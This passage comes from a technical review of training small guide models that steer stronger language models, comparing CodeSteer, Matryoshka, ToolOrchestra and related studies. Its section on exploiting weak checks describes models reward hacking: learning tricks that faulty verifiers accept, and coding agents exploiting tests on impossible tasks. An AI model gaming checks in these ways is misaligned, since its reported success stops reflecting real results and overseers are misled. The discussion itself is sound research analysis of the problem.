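- It lets the solver discard its earlier replies and start again, with a reward if hiding those replies makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.

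Untrained models hardly ever start again by themselves, so GPT-4o wrote examples by inserting faulty steps into existing dialogues, followed by a restart. The influence reward needs some care, because a misleading message can have as much influence as a helpful one. It counts for a tenth as much as the outcome. (The formula in the paper gives influential messages the lower value, which is probably a misprint.)

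The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | One model trained with GRPO | ReMA | Dr. MAMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.70% | 42.62% | 48.07% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.08% | 51.97% | 58.43% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58.05% | 57.24% | 62.49% |

At every model size, ReMA did worse than a single trained model and Dr. MAMR did better. With the seven-billion-parameter model, ReMA's reward fell to zero after about 150 training steps, while Dr. MAMR's training stayed stable. However, four of ReMA's seven scores at that size match, to two decimals, those Wan and colleagues published for the single-round version, which they trained on a different set of problems. If Zhang and colleagues reused those scores, part of the difference between ReMA and Dr. MAMR could come from the training data.

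Their tests of the separate changes avoid this problem. On OlympiadBench, accuracy was 52.34% with all three changes, 50.58% without restarts, 47.85% with the division by rounds put back, and 45.31% without the influence reward. The order was similar on three other benchmarks, but two of those are so small that a difference of 7 points can come from two or three problems. Removing the division by rounds therefore seems to help, even if the explanation for it is only partly right.

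Zhang and colleagues also tried scoring every round with a model trained to judge steps in mathematical reasoning. Training collapsed after only 30 steps. They blame reward hacking but give no examples of what the model exploited. According to their formula, they also added the score to the ratio between the new and old probabilities of a message, which is normally used to limit the size of an update. That alone could have made training unstable.

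CodeSteer avoids a lazy task model because GPT-4o's weights don't change, but it doesn't measure whether GPT-4o follows the guidance. The blocking test requires access to a model's attention, but researchers could instead compare GPT-4o's answers with and without a given message.

### Exploiting weak checks

Each of these failures can occur even if the program that checks the answer makes no mistakes. If it does make mistakes, a guide can also learn to exploit them. A stored data set contains a fixed number of these errors, but repeated cycles of sampling and training can multiply them. Suppose 2% of a model's outputs use a trick that the check always accepts, and the check accepts 30% of the rest. If the researchers keep the accepted outputs, train the model to reproduce them and sample again, the odds of the trick grow by a factor of 3.3 each time. Its share rises to 6% after one cycle,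 19% after two and 43% after three. CodeSteer samples its pairs only once, so its guide model can't keep reinforcing a trick in this way, but RL can because it samples new outputs throughout training.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured this with language models that check medical and scientific answers against lists of criteria. The weaker checker agreed with the majority of a reference panel on 76–82% of its decisions, and the stronger one on 92%. The training reward and the panel's assessment diverged most under the weaker checker. The stronger checker, which costs much more to run, reduced the exploitation but did not eliminate it. Throughout training, the panel continued to reject some of the criteria that the checker newly credited.

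A trick spreads more when it works on more questions. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found that hacking increased when the same false positive applied to more questions, in three training set-ups and at every learning rate at which training converged. Because the model uses the same weights for every question, a trick learned on one becomes more likely on the others. The effect disappeared when the researchers used a separate copy of the model for each question, which confirms the mechanism. Separate copies aren't a practical remedy, though, because a guide model is useful only if it carries over what it learns from one question to others. Varying the checks might help, since one trick would then pass fewer of them, but this is only a suggestion.

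Most studies can detect hacking only indirectly, for example from a fall in scores on separate tests. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used a task in which programs can check both a decision and the reason given for it, then compared these exact rewards with seven deliberately faulty verifiers. When the exact reward covered only the decision, models reached the maximum within a few steps and had nothing left to learn from, although a right decision can still have a wrong explanation. The experiments used four-billion-parameter models and a single kind of task.

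Unsolvable questions also encourage exploits, since only an exploit can earn a reward on them. *Honesty Is a Race* cites work in which programming agents given impossible tasks often exploited the tests. Anyone who generates puzzles for a guide model should therefore make sure each has a solution.

CodeSteer's symbolic checker would be particularly easy to exploit as a reward, because a guide could satisfy it by asking GPT-4o for useless loops and arithmetic. Chen and colleagues give the checker's report to the guide but leave it out of the tree score, so requesting a needlessly complicated program earns nothing unless the answer is right.

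## What happens when the guide, the task model or the tasks change?

A guide model trained using a sound score can still fail in use, because its training data only shows how one guide steered one task model through one set of tasks. If any of the three changes, situations arise that the training didn't cover. To measure the effect of one change, researchers have to hold the other two fixed.

- **The guide** changes as soon as training starts. Researchers can run the trained guide on the old tasks, have the demonstrator write guidance for the histories it reaches, and compare the two models' choices round by round.
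- **The task model** changes when users switch to another one or its developer updates it. The test is to repeat the same questions with the new task model, once with the trained guide, once with an untrained guide and once with none.
- **The tasks** change when users bring new kinds of problems. This test also needs runs without the guide, because the new tasks may simply be harder.

### How mistakes compound over rounds

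CodeSteer's demonstrations come from GPT-4o with hints, but the trained guide is a smaller model that doesn't get hints. Eventually the guide writes a message that GPT-4o wouldn't have written. The task model replies to it, and the guide then has to continue from a history that its demonstrations don't cover.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard result for this problem. Suppose that a model $\pi$ imitates an expert $\pi^*$ for $T$ steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1. If the model errs with average probability $\epsilon$ in the situations that the expert reaches, its total cost $J$ satisfies

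$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

Isolated mistakes would add only $T\epsilon$. The second factor of $T$ appears because one early mistake can cause a mistake at every later step. In the table, a guide works for five rounds, and its average error rate on the demonstrator's histories is always 5%.

| How the guide errs | Expected wrong messages in five rounds |
|---|---|
| 5% chance in every round, whatever happened before | 0.25 |
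| 5% chance in every round, but after one mistake all later messages are wrong | 0.70 |
| 25% chance in round 1, and all later messages are wrong only if the first was | 1.25 |

The last row reaches the bound of $5^2 \times 0.05 = 1.25$. It is also the most worrying case for CodeSteer, because the demonstrations conflict most about the opening message.

The bound describes the worst case, though. In CodeSteer, a switch to code in round 2 can undo a poor opening, and the forced switches in the demonstrations give the guide examples of this. Ross and colleagues also prove a milder bound, $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that a single mistake can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. $u$ is small when the expert can recover quickly. For this bound, however, $\epsilon$ must be the error rate in the situations that the trained model reaches, and ordinary SFT doesn't control that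 rate.

Five rounds also leave little time for errors to build up. Agents that repair software can take 80 turns, and Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied such agents in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*. They converted trajectories into vectors, compared a student model's with its expert's, and found that the mismatch grew as a trajectory went on.

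### Demonstrations for the guide's own histories

Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The current model acts, the expert states what it would have done in each situation the model reached, and the model trains on these answers and all earlier ones. If the expert can recover from the model's mistakes, the expected cost after enough repetitions grows only in proportion to $T$.

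*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) adapted this to software agents. Either the student or the teacher, chosen at random, acts at each turn, and the teacher's share of turns shrinks as training goes on. The teacher writes a target action for every turn, even when the student acts. The eight-billion-parameter student solved 29.8% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, 3.6 points more than the best alternative. That alternative also trained on the student's own trajectories, so those trajectories alone don't explain the gain. On 100 reserved tasks from the training collection, the lead was only three tasks.

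Lauffer and colleagues instead let the student begin and had the expert take over at a random point in the first 30 turns. They trained only on the expert's part, and only if the final program passed all its tests. Students trained this way solved 13–14% more tasks, in relative terms, than those trained by pure imitation. Training on trajectories that the student had completed alone, even successful ones, could make it much worse. Some contained long loops in which the student kept rereading the same files, and the tests didn't detect this.

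The takeover method seems better suited to guide models than DAgger. In DAgger, the teacher's target message never reaches the task model when the student acts, so the message can't be tested by checking the outcome, and guidance is hard to grade by reading. With a takeover, the trained guide could write rounds 1 and 2, GPT-4o with hints could continue from round 3, and a program could check the result. Neither project trained a guide model, so this is untested. CodeSteer's preference trees are a partial example, because fine-tuned versions of the guide write all the messages in them.

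### Stale pairs

However, those trees become outdated as training changes the guide. The guide may stop writing either message in a pair, and it then learns little from comparing them. The scores become outdated too, because they depend on how old versions of the guide followed up each message.

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse a model performs after training on old preference pairs. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics with DPO and varied how often they updated the model that wrote the answers to the latest trained version.

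| Source of the pairs | Accuracy on Math500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 47.4% |
| All sampled before training | 53.7% |
| Model replaced every 100 updates | 58.9% |
| Model replaced every 10 updates | 57.2% |
| Model replaced at every update | 58.7% |

The standard errors are 1.1 to 1.6 points, so the last three rows are about equal. Replacing the pairs occasionally was enough to get the full benefit. This matters for guides because every new batch of pairs requires new calls to the task model. But the experiment involved single answers, and old pairs may hurt performance more in a multi-round exchange, where the follow-up messages change as well.

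### When both messages become less likely

DPO has a second weakness, which fresh pairs don't fix. It can make the guide less likely to write the better message, because its loss depends only on how the probability of that message changes relative to that of the worse one. For example, the loss falls by the same amount whether the better message's probability doubles and the worse one's halves, or the better one's halves and the worse one's falls to an eighth.

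Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this *likelihood displacement*. They trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, on one prompt at a time to answer "No" rather than "Never". Averaged over ten prompts, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, and "Yes" was among the answers that became more likely. In a larger experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

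They trace the effect mainly to pairs whose two answers are too similar, as measured by the model's internal representations. When training lowers the probability of the worse answer in such a pair, it also lowers the probability of the better one. Removing the most similar pairs prevented the drop in refusals, and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss.

Later papers found the same pattern. In *DPO-Shift* (2025), the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers both fell on test data too, and *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports the same fall in a 410-million-parameter model. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues offer a further explanation in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026). The usual derivation of DPO penalises every departure from the reference model, but they prove that the same loss also follows from a problem that penalises departures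 only on the answers in the data. If some answer outside the data would earn at least as high a reward, the best solution to this second problem cuts both answers in a pair to at most $1/e$, or 37%, of their original probability. They propose a different loss that resists this fall.

Guide models are prone to displacement because sibling messages tend to be similar, although CodeSteer's sampling method makes them more varied. Whether displacement does harm depends on which messages become more likely. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) links it to worse performance in mathematics and reasoning, where few answers are correct. Many wordings of "search all the combinations" work equally well, but a guide that becomes more likely to accept wrong answers would do worse. Chen and colleagues don't report the messages' probabilities, but DPO improved results on 26 of their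 37 tasks, so any displacement was probably harmless on most of them.

### Repeated sampling in Matryoshka

When probability moves to messages outside the data, nobody has tested those messages with the task model. Sampling again from the trained guide would reveal them, and Li and colleagues built *Matryoshka*'s training around such a cycle. In cycle $m$, the current guide writes new guidance, the outcome check sorts it into successes and failures, and both join the pools from earlier cycles:

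$$\mathcal{D}_+^{(m)} = \{\text{new successes}\} \cup \mathcal{D}_+^{(m-1)}, \qquad \mathcal{D}_-^{(m)} = \{\text{new failures}\} \cup \mathcal{D}_-^{(m-1)}.$$

They draw pairs from the pools and train the next version with DPO, using the current version as the reference model. These are the results on the 134 household tasks of ALFWorld.

| Stage | New pairs | Success rate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
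| Untrained guide | – | 81.3% | 109 |
| SFT | – | 88.1% | 118 |
| First cycle of DPO | 4,844 | 94.8% | 127 |
| Second cycle of DPO | 1,586 | 95.5% | 128 |

By the second cycle, only seven tasks were left to gain. The better guide also failed less often, so the same 8,810 training tasks produced a third as many new pairs as the first cycle had. Li and colleagues added these to the old pairs, so three quarters of the pairs in the second cycle still came from the guide before any DPO.

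The net gain of one task came from solving three more tasks that involve examining an object under a lamp and two fewer that involve cooling one. No comparison run made a second pass over the old pairs alone, so either the extra training or the fresh samples could explain the change. In a separate test, a quarter of the training data was enough to solve 127 tasks. ALFWorld therefore seems too easy for this guide to be a useful test of whether repeated sampling helps.

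Keeping old pairs is less risky in *Matryoshka* than it would be in CodeSteer. *Matryoshka*'s guide writes only an opening plan, so the label depends on GPT-3.5, which hasn't changed. In a multi-round exchange, the label also depends on the guide's later messages, which change when the guide does.

One drawback of replacing the reference model is that the guide can move further from the original, because DPO limits only its distance from the current reference. Suppose that a good plan and a bad one are equally likely at first, and that the best solution of the first cycle raises the odds of the good plan to 9 to 1. If the values of the plans stay the same, the best solution of the next cycle is 81 to 1 with the new reference, compared with 9 to 1 with the original.

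In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) analysed what happens if such cycles continue. When the reference is always the last version and the preferences follow a consistent order, the model eventually puts all its probability on the top answer. When the preferences run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, the model can keep oscillating. Keeping the reference partly tied to the original model prevents complete collapse, although strong updates can still bring the model close to it. They proved this for a relative of DPO, reached similar conclusions for DPO itself, and confirmed the behaviour in simulations with four candidate answers per question.

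Two cycles are far from that limit. Outcome scores also place all guidance on one scale, so circular preferences should arise mainly where a language model acts as judge. The more realistic risk is concentration, where the guide always writes the same message for a given history. One good message per history is all a guide needs, but researchers can't build new pairs from identical samples, and the guide has few alternatives to offer when the task model changes.

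### A different task model

Chen and colleagues trained CodeSteer's guide with GPT-4o as the only task model, then tested it with three others on five tasks. The table shows success rates with and without the guide.

| Task | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral Large | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial Calculation | 48 → 66% | 25 → 34% | 12 → 29% |
| Eight queens | 4 → 87% | 60 → 41% | 0 → 16% |
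| Reversi | 0 → 45% | 0 → 33% | 0 → 32% |
| Constrained linear arrangement | 73 → 90% | 47 → 48% | 25 → 9% |
| Sudoku | 0 → 100% | 0 → 100% | 0 → 95% |
| Average normalised score | 29.1 → 92.0 | 31.0 → 59.8 | 8.6 → 42.3 |

The normalised score rises by 41.8 points on average, which Chen and colleagues take as evidence that the guide generalises well. Much of this gain comes from Sudoku. Without that task, the plain success rate rises by 41 points for Claude, 12 for GPT-3.5 and only 6 for Mistral. Sudoku also requires little skill from the guide, since GPT-4o solved every puzzle when a fixed prompt told it to write code. The five tasks were also ones where the guide had clearly helped GPT-4o, so the average probably overstates what a new task model would gain on the full set.

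Two results are outright failures. Mistral fell from 60% to 41% on eight queens, and GPT-3.5 fell from 25% to 9% on constrained arrangement, a puzzle about putting items in order. If each figure is based on 100 questions, as in the main tests, neither drop is likely to be due to chance.

Eight queens was also one of the held-out tasks, so Mistral's result combines a new task model with a new task. The task alone can't be the cause, because the same guide raised GPT-4o from 8% to 78% on it. More likely, the guide had learned to steer a model whose own approach to such puzzles rarely works, so replacing that approach does no harm, whereas Mistral's own approach worked more than half the time. The self-answer checker also changes with the task model, which writes the test program, so a model that writes poorer tests gives the guide less reliable reports.

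On constrained arrangement, GPT-4o does better in words (84%) than in code (60%). GPT-3.5 may have received advice it couldn't carry out, which Lingam and colleagues' notion of executability is meant to capture. Chen and colleagues suggest that stronger models benefit more because they write better code and reflect better on their answers. Claude's results fit this explanation, but GPT-3.5 gained more than Mistral on average.

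The table has no column for an untrained guide, so it doesn't show how much training added beyond what any guide would add. Li and colleagues did include an untrained guide for comparison. They trained a guide to summarise a user's history for GPT-4o-mini, then used it unchanged with GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The figures below are the trained guide's results minus the untrained guide's.

| Task | GPT-4o-mini (used in training) | GPT-3.5 | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
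|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a citation, accuracy in points | +2.9 | +0.9 | +0.5 |
| Sorting news, accuracy in points | +2.5 | +0.8 | +1.4 |
| Tagging films, accuracy in points | +3.9 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Writing headlines, word overlap in points | +4.0 | +1.6 | +1.9 |
| Predicting ratings of 1 to 5, average error | −0.029 | −0.048 | −0.067 |

On the first four tasks, training lost more than half of its benefit in all but one case. The benefit grew on the ratings task, perhaps because a good summary of how generously someone rates products is useful to any model. Gemini's accuracy in sorting news rose from 70.0% to 82.5% with the trained guide and to 81.1% with the untrained guide, which served as the control, so training the guide added only 1.4 percentage points.

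The same happened in mathematics. Training a guide with GPT-3.5 on GSM8K raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 1.5 points but GPT-4o-mini's by only 0.2, as GPT-4o-mini already solved 95.4% of the problems with the untrained guide. GPT-4o-mini had more room to improve on GSM-Hard, which has similar problems with more difficult numbers, but training lowered its accuracy there by 0.1 points. These task models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how either guide would work with current ones.

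### New tasks

CodeSteer's normalised score was 88.1 on the 28 training tasks and 81.3 on the nine held-out ones. This gap alone is weak evidence of overfitting, because methods that never trained on these tasks also have gaps between the two sets.

| Method | Training tasks | Held-out tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 59.3 | 34.5 | 24.8 |
| GPT-4o as both guide (with hints) and task model | 77.0 | 67.9 | 9.1 |
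| Small model trained to choose code or text once | 79.7 | 72.1 | 7.6 |
| CodeSteer | 88.1 | 81.3 | 6.8 |
| OpenAI's o1, without a guide | 83.8 | 79.4 | 4.4 |

The held-out tasks were harder for every method compared, and CodeSteer's drop in score was among the smaller ones. This supports Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the guide didn't overfit.

However, nine tasks give only a rough estimate. CodeSteer's normalised scores on them range from 40 to 100, so their average has a standard error of about 7 points, which is as large as the gap. Most of the gap comes from Cryptanalysis, a code-breaking task where CodeSteer solved 24% of the puzzles. Without it, the held-out average would be 86.5.

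CodeSteer's gain over GPT-4o alone was larger on the nine held-out tasks than on the training tasks, but two of the nine account for over 40% of the held-out gain, measured in plain success rates. CodeSteer raised success on these two, letter counting and long multiplication, from 12% to 96% and from 11% to 95%. GPT-4o scored 100% on both when a fixed prompt told it to write code, so a guide that had learned only to prefer code would have done as well. Eight queens and 2048 are better tests, because the code prompt reached only 35% and 28% on them. CodeSteer reached 78% and 56%, which suggests that it had learned something useful about when to reject an answer or ask for a better program.

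Like the training tasks, all nine are short, self-contained puzzles with definite answers, and most can readily be solved with a program. Chen and colleagues drew them at random from the same set of 37 tasks, so the split tests whether the guide can handle new puzzles of this kind. It doesn't test open-ended writing, questions that depend on facts outside the prompt, or software projects with many files. The self-answer checker would also be much less reliable on such tasks.

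The CodeSteer paper also tests one other kind of change, making four of the tasks progressively harder. GPT-4o alone and o1 eventually failed, while CodeSteer kept working, as a program that searches for the answer often can when the numbers grow. A more demanding test of generality would hold out a whole category of tasks, for example by training on execution and reasoning and testing on planning. SymBench's published generators make that possible without writing new puzzles.

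## How much does a trained guide add, and is a fixed data set needed?

In early 2025, Chen and colleagues reported that CodeSteer raised GPT-4o's average score on their 37 tasks from 53.3 to 86.4. That put it ahead of OpenAI's o1 (82.7) and DeepSeek's R1 (76.8), two models that reason at length before they answer. Training the guide explains only part of the gain, because the same loop scored 74.8 when GPT-4o guided itself using a prompt with hints. A Llama model trained to choose once between code and text scored 77.9.

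### What the average score hides

All these figures are normalised scores, which express each success rate relative to the best method's rate on that task. Averaging them across tasks can hide a large failure on one task. In Blocksworld, o1 solved every question and CodeSteer solved 52%, but this gap lowers CodeSteer's overall score by only 1.3 points.

The next table adds plain success rates, averaged over the 37 tasks. The token counts leave out the small trained models.

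| Method | Normalised score | Plain success rate | Tokens per question | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 53.3 | 46.7% | 566 | 8.2 |
| GPT-4o as guide (with hints) and task model | 74.8 | 65.9% | 1,193 | 27.3 |
| Trained model chooses code or text once | 77.9 | 68.8% | 587 | 20.1 |
| CodeSteer | 86.4 | 75.2% | 4,693 | 63.8 |
| R1 | 76.8 | 69.0% | 6,397 | 68.6 |
| o1 | 82.7 | 72.3% | not reported | 70.5 |

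By the plain rates, the loop with a prompted guide achieves about two thirds of CodeSteer's gain over GPT-4o alone. This only roughly separates the effect of the loop from that of the training, because the two guides are different models and only GPT-4o had hints. Using an untrained Llama as the guide would give a cleaner comparison, but Chen and colleagues don't report one.

CodeSteer's lead over o1 is also narrower than it looks. CodeSteer did worse than o1 on 20 of the 37 tasks and better on 15. It solved all of the Sudokus, while o1, which reasoned only in words, solved none. Without Sudoku, the plain success rates are 74.5% for CodeSteer and 74.3% for o1.

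The one-time choice is a harder test of whether several rounds are worthwhile, since Chen and colleagues trained that model on the same tasks and the same amount of data. CodeSteer scored 6.4 points higher on average, doing better on 24 tasks and worse on nine. A fifth of its total lead comes from the game of 24, where it succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 43% for the one-time choice. CodeSteer also used eight times as many GPT-4o tokens and took three times as long. Running the guide on four graphics processors instead of one cut the time to 45.4 seconds.

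Extra tokens don't necessarily help. One baseline had GPT-4o answer in words and in code and combine the two, which took 3,932 tokens and scored only 63.1. A fairer baseline would use CodeSteer's budget to sample about eight answers after the one-time choice and let the self-answer checker pick one. Chen and colleagues don't report this comparison, so some of CodeSteer's advantage may come from having more attempts.

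Newer models have overtaken GPT-4o, o1 and R1, so CodeSteer's place in that ranking is weak evidence of how useful it is today. Experiments with guides that learn from live interaction use more recent task models.

### Training without demonstrations

Asawa and colleagues trained ordinary open models as guides with GRPO, the method that compares each reward with its group's average. Here the group is several pieces of advice for the same question, and the reward is the score of the task model's answer. With $A$ for a message's advantage, training maximises the average of

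$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big), \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(g \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(g \mid s)}.$$

The ratio $\rho$ measures how much more likely the message $g$ has become since the guide wrote it, and the clip function limits this ratio to a narrow range around 1. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, there is no further gain from raising the probability of a successful message once it is 20% more likely than before. This keeps a single batch of lucky answers from changing the guide too much.

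Asawa and colleagues used three designs:

- In the two-step design, the guide advises from the question alone and the task model answers.
- In the three-step design, the task model makes a first attempt, the guide comments on it, and the task model revises. Researchers can store the first attempts and reuse them throughout training, but in use the task model has to answer twice.
- In the multi-turn design, the guide gives new advice as the task model works.

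In another setup, the task model chose when to request advice, but strong models hardly ever did. The table shows results with the task models used in training.

| Task | Task model | No guide | Untrained guide | Trained guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax calculations, accuracy | GPT-4.1 mini | 64.8% | 52.0% | 76.8% |
| Translation from Kalamang, similarity to a reference | GPT-4o mini | 33.1 | 33.2 | 45.8 |
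| Software issues resolved | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.2% | 52.6% | 61.2% |
| Steps per software issue | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.1 | 13.7 | 14.4 |

The tax experiment used the three-step design, which Asawa and colleagues expected to protect against harmful advice, but the untrained guide still did harm. In the software experiment, an untrained guide reduced the number of steps but left more issues unresolved. Training the guide kept most of that reduction and restored the success rate. The reward was 0 for an unresolved issue and between 0.5 and 1 for a resolved one, with more for fewer steps. Giving up early therefore brought no reward, which made an extra rule like the one CodeSteer uses for its pairs unnecessary.

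Asawa and colleagues estimate that the 32,000 calls for one training run would cost thousands of dollars with a frontier model. They instead trained the guides with cheap task models, then gave the finished guides to stronger ones. On the tax questions, GPT-5.2 rose from 67.2% to 85.6%. On the software issues, Gemini 3 Pro resolved about as many but needed 26.3 steps instead of 31.7, a saving of 17%. The 24.6% saving in the paper's abstract is for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

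The gain was small where the stronger model already knew the domain. GPT-5 alone scored 46.2 on translating Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, which was slightly better than GPT-4o mini with the trained guide. Adding the guide raised GPT-5's score only to 47.8. On MATH-500, a guide trained for GPT-4o mini brought no significant improvement. The test sets are also small. GPT-5.2's gain on the tax questions amounts to fewer than five cases, and all 49 software issues come from one Python library.

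Through live training, a guide can also learn advice that a demonstrator could only guess at. In one experiment, each of five users had a preferred review length between 10 and 1,000 words, which neither model was told. The reward was higher the closer GPT-4o mini's review came to that length. The guide learned which length to advise for each user's name, and the reward reached 0.94 out of 1. With 100 users, the reward rose from 0.62 without a guide to 0.85 with one.

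If the task model's weights are available, training it directly works better than training a guide. Asawa and colleagues compared the two on Kalamang with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. RL on the model itself raised its score from 31.2 to 42.4, and RL on a smaller guide raised it to 39.0, about 70% of that gain.

### Newer task models and targeted corrections

Agrawal and colleagues trained eight-billion-parameter Qwen models to guide two newer task models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table shows accuracy on 320 test tasks from BFCL-v3, a benchmark in which a model must use software tools over several turns.

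| Guide | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 54.9% |
| Untrained Qwen | 56.1% | 54.2% |
| An untrained copy of the task model | 59.2% | 60.4% |
| Qwen after GRPO | 61.4% | 58.9% |
| Qwen after GRPO with selected corrections | 67.8% | 63.1% |

Training clearly helped, but GRPO alone added only about 4 points over having no guide. With Claude, the GRPO-trained guide did worse than a second, untrained Claude, which would cost more to run. The averages for the trained guides had a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points across three training runs, so the gains in the last row are much larger than the variation between runs.

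GRPO has a weakness in long exchanges because it gives all the guide's messages the same advantage. If the guide gives good advice in round 1 and bad advice in round 4, and the attempt fails, training makes both less likely. CodeSteer's trees score the messages separately, but this requires many extra branches. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026), which also starts without demonstrations, lists how it assigns credit as one of its differences from Asawa and colleagues' method.

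The corrections in the last row address the same weakness. After an imperfect attempt, a language model marks up to five pieces of advice and explains what would have been better. A copy of the guide that sees this feedback then acts as a teacher for the guide, which doesn't see it. A correction may concern advice that made no difference, so Agrawal and colleagues calculate how likely the task model's recorded reply is with and without the advice. They use the guide's own probabilities, so the test doesn't need Gemini's or Claude's. They keep a correction only if the advice changes this likelihood more than nearly all unrelated advice does, or if the guide had given no advice at that point.

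Most of the gain came from this selection. Learning from every correction raised accuracy only to 62.7% with Gemini and 59.7% with Claude, and learning from a random selection of the same size gave 62.9% and 60.6%. Detailed feedback on single messages can therefore add a lot to live training, but only if researchers direct it to the messages that matter.

The advantage was smaller on new kinds of tasks. On four other benchmarks, guides trained with selected corrections raised the average score by 2.7 points with Gemini and 3.6 with Claude. Guides trained with GRPO alone raised the averages by less than a point, and untrained guides lowered both.

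### Workflows and teams of models

Other projects give the guide model more control than an advisor has. Nie, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-for-Strong*, trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python programs that call a stronger model, for example to translate a problem, solve it several times and take a majority vote. The guide receives each program's accuracy on questions with known answers, along with some of the errors, and writes a revised version. A program earns a reward of 1 if it beats all earlier ones, 0.5 if it beats only the last one, and 0 otherwise.

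Nie and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning, but it uses a fixed data set, because running new programs throughout training would cost too much. They sampled five programs at each step, continued from the best, and kept the others as shorter examples. The main experiment used only 212 trajectories and about one hour on a graphics processor. Training then imitates all the programs but gives each one the weight $e^{r/\tau}$, where $r$ is its reward and $\tau = 0.4$. A program with a reward of 1 therefore counts about 12 times as much as a failure. (The printed formula adds this weight instead of multiplying by it, which is probably a misprint, since an added constant wouldn't affect training.)

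With GPT-4o mini as the task model, the average over seven benchmarks was 69.1 with an untrained guide, 67.7 after ordinary SFT of the guide on the same data, and 74.3 after training with the reward weights. Two benchmarks, one of arithmetic with difficult numbers and one of short programs, account for nearly three quarters of the lead over SFT. Still, the result suggests that a small stored data set can be enough if it records how well each attempt worked. However, this guide has an advantage over CodeSteer's when in use, because it can test its programs on questions with known answers before choosing one.

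Su, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ToolOrchestra*, trained an eight-billion-parameter orchestrator with GRPO. Over up to 50 turns, it can search the web, run code or call other models, including GPT-5. The training uses no written examples of good orchestration. Some practice tasks come from an existing question collection, and most of the rest are synthetic. A language model invents a database and a set of tools for a field such as travel or medicine, then writes tasks with the correct sequence of tool calls. A second model makes the tasks harder. Su and colleagues removed a task if the correct calls produced an error, if language models could not solve it in eight attempts, or if it needed no action. This left 4,063 tasks in ten fields.

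A program can check these tasks by comparing the final database with the one the correct calls produce. It also checks that the orchestrator mentioned the required information and worked on the right entries. Live training therefore removed the need for stored guidance, but it still needed synthetic data and careful filtering.

The reward is 0 for a failed task. The reward for a solved task depends on how much a user cares about accuracy, cost, speed and particular tools. The next table compares the trained orchestrator with the untrained model in the same role, and with GPT-5 working alone with search and code. HLE contains very hard academic questions, FRAMES requires facts from several web pages, and τ²-Bench simulates customer service. The cost is an average over HLE and FRAMES.

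| System | HLE | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with basic tools | 35.1% | 74.0% | 77.7% | 30.2 cents |
| Untrained orchestrator | 30.6% | 68.9% | 72.3% | 27.6 cents |
| Trained orchestrator | 37.1% | 76.3% | 80.2% | 9.2 cents |

Training the orchestrator raised scores by 6.5 to 7.9 points and cut the cost by two thirds. Much of the saving comes from calling expensive models less often. In a separate test, the untrained model sent 73% of its tasks to GPT-5, despite being prompted to keep costs low. Using a stronger model as the orchestrator didn't help either. When GPT-5 could delegate to other models, it mostly called itself or GPT-5-mini, and its HLE score dropped from 35.1% to 21.2%.

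Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentOrch*, studied a case where good examples do exist. They took 3,000 automated workflows from business software and trained models to write a whole workflow from a task description. These models direct tools, not another language model. The accuracy measure combines two things: whether the right steps ran and whether they had the right effects.

| Model | Untrained | After SFT | After SFT and RL |
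|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 28.6% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.8% | 25.5% | 27.2% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 4.1% | 19.9% | 23.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 12.7% | 19.6% | 19.1% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 14.3% | 17.9% | 21.7% |

SFT improved all five models, by 10.3 points on average. RL then improved three of them and made the other two slightly worse, for a further average gain of 1.6 points. But the RL reward measured how closely a workflow matched the stored one, without the workflow being run, so a different workflow that worked equally well earned less. The results are therefore weak evidence about RL that rewards real outcomes, where a guide can discover advice that no example contains.

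### Stored or live data?

None of these projects trains the same guide on the same tasks both ways with an equal budget, so we can only compare their separate strengths and the resources they used. Producing stored data doesn't always take fewer model calls. If CodeSteer's training questions were as hard as its test questions, its 12,043 successful demonstrations would have taken about 22,000 exchanges. Each exchange needed at least one answer and one self-check from GPT-4o, which makes more than 40,000 calls, not counting those GPT-4o handled as the guide or those needed for the preference trees. However, these calls covered 28 tasks, while Asawa and colleagues' 32,000 calls would cover one domain with 200 questions. Researchers can also reuse stored data for every new training run, as Chen and colleagues could when they compared different round weights.

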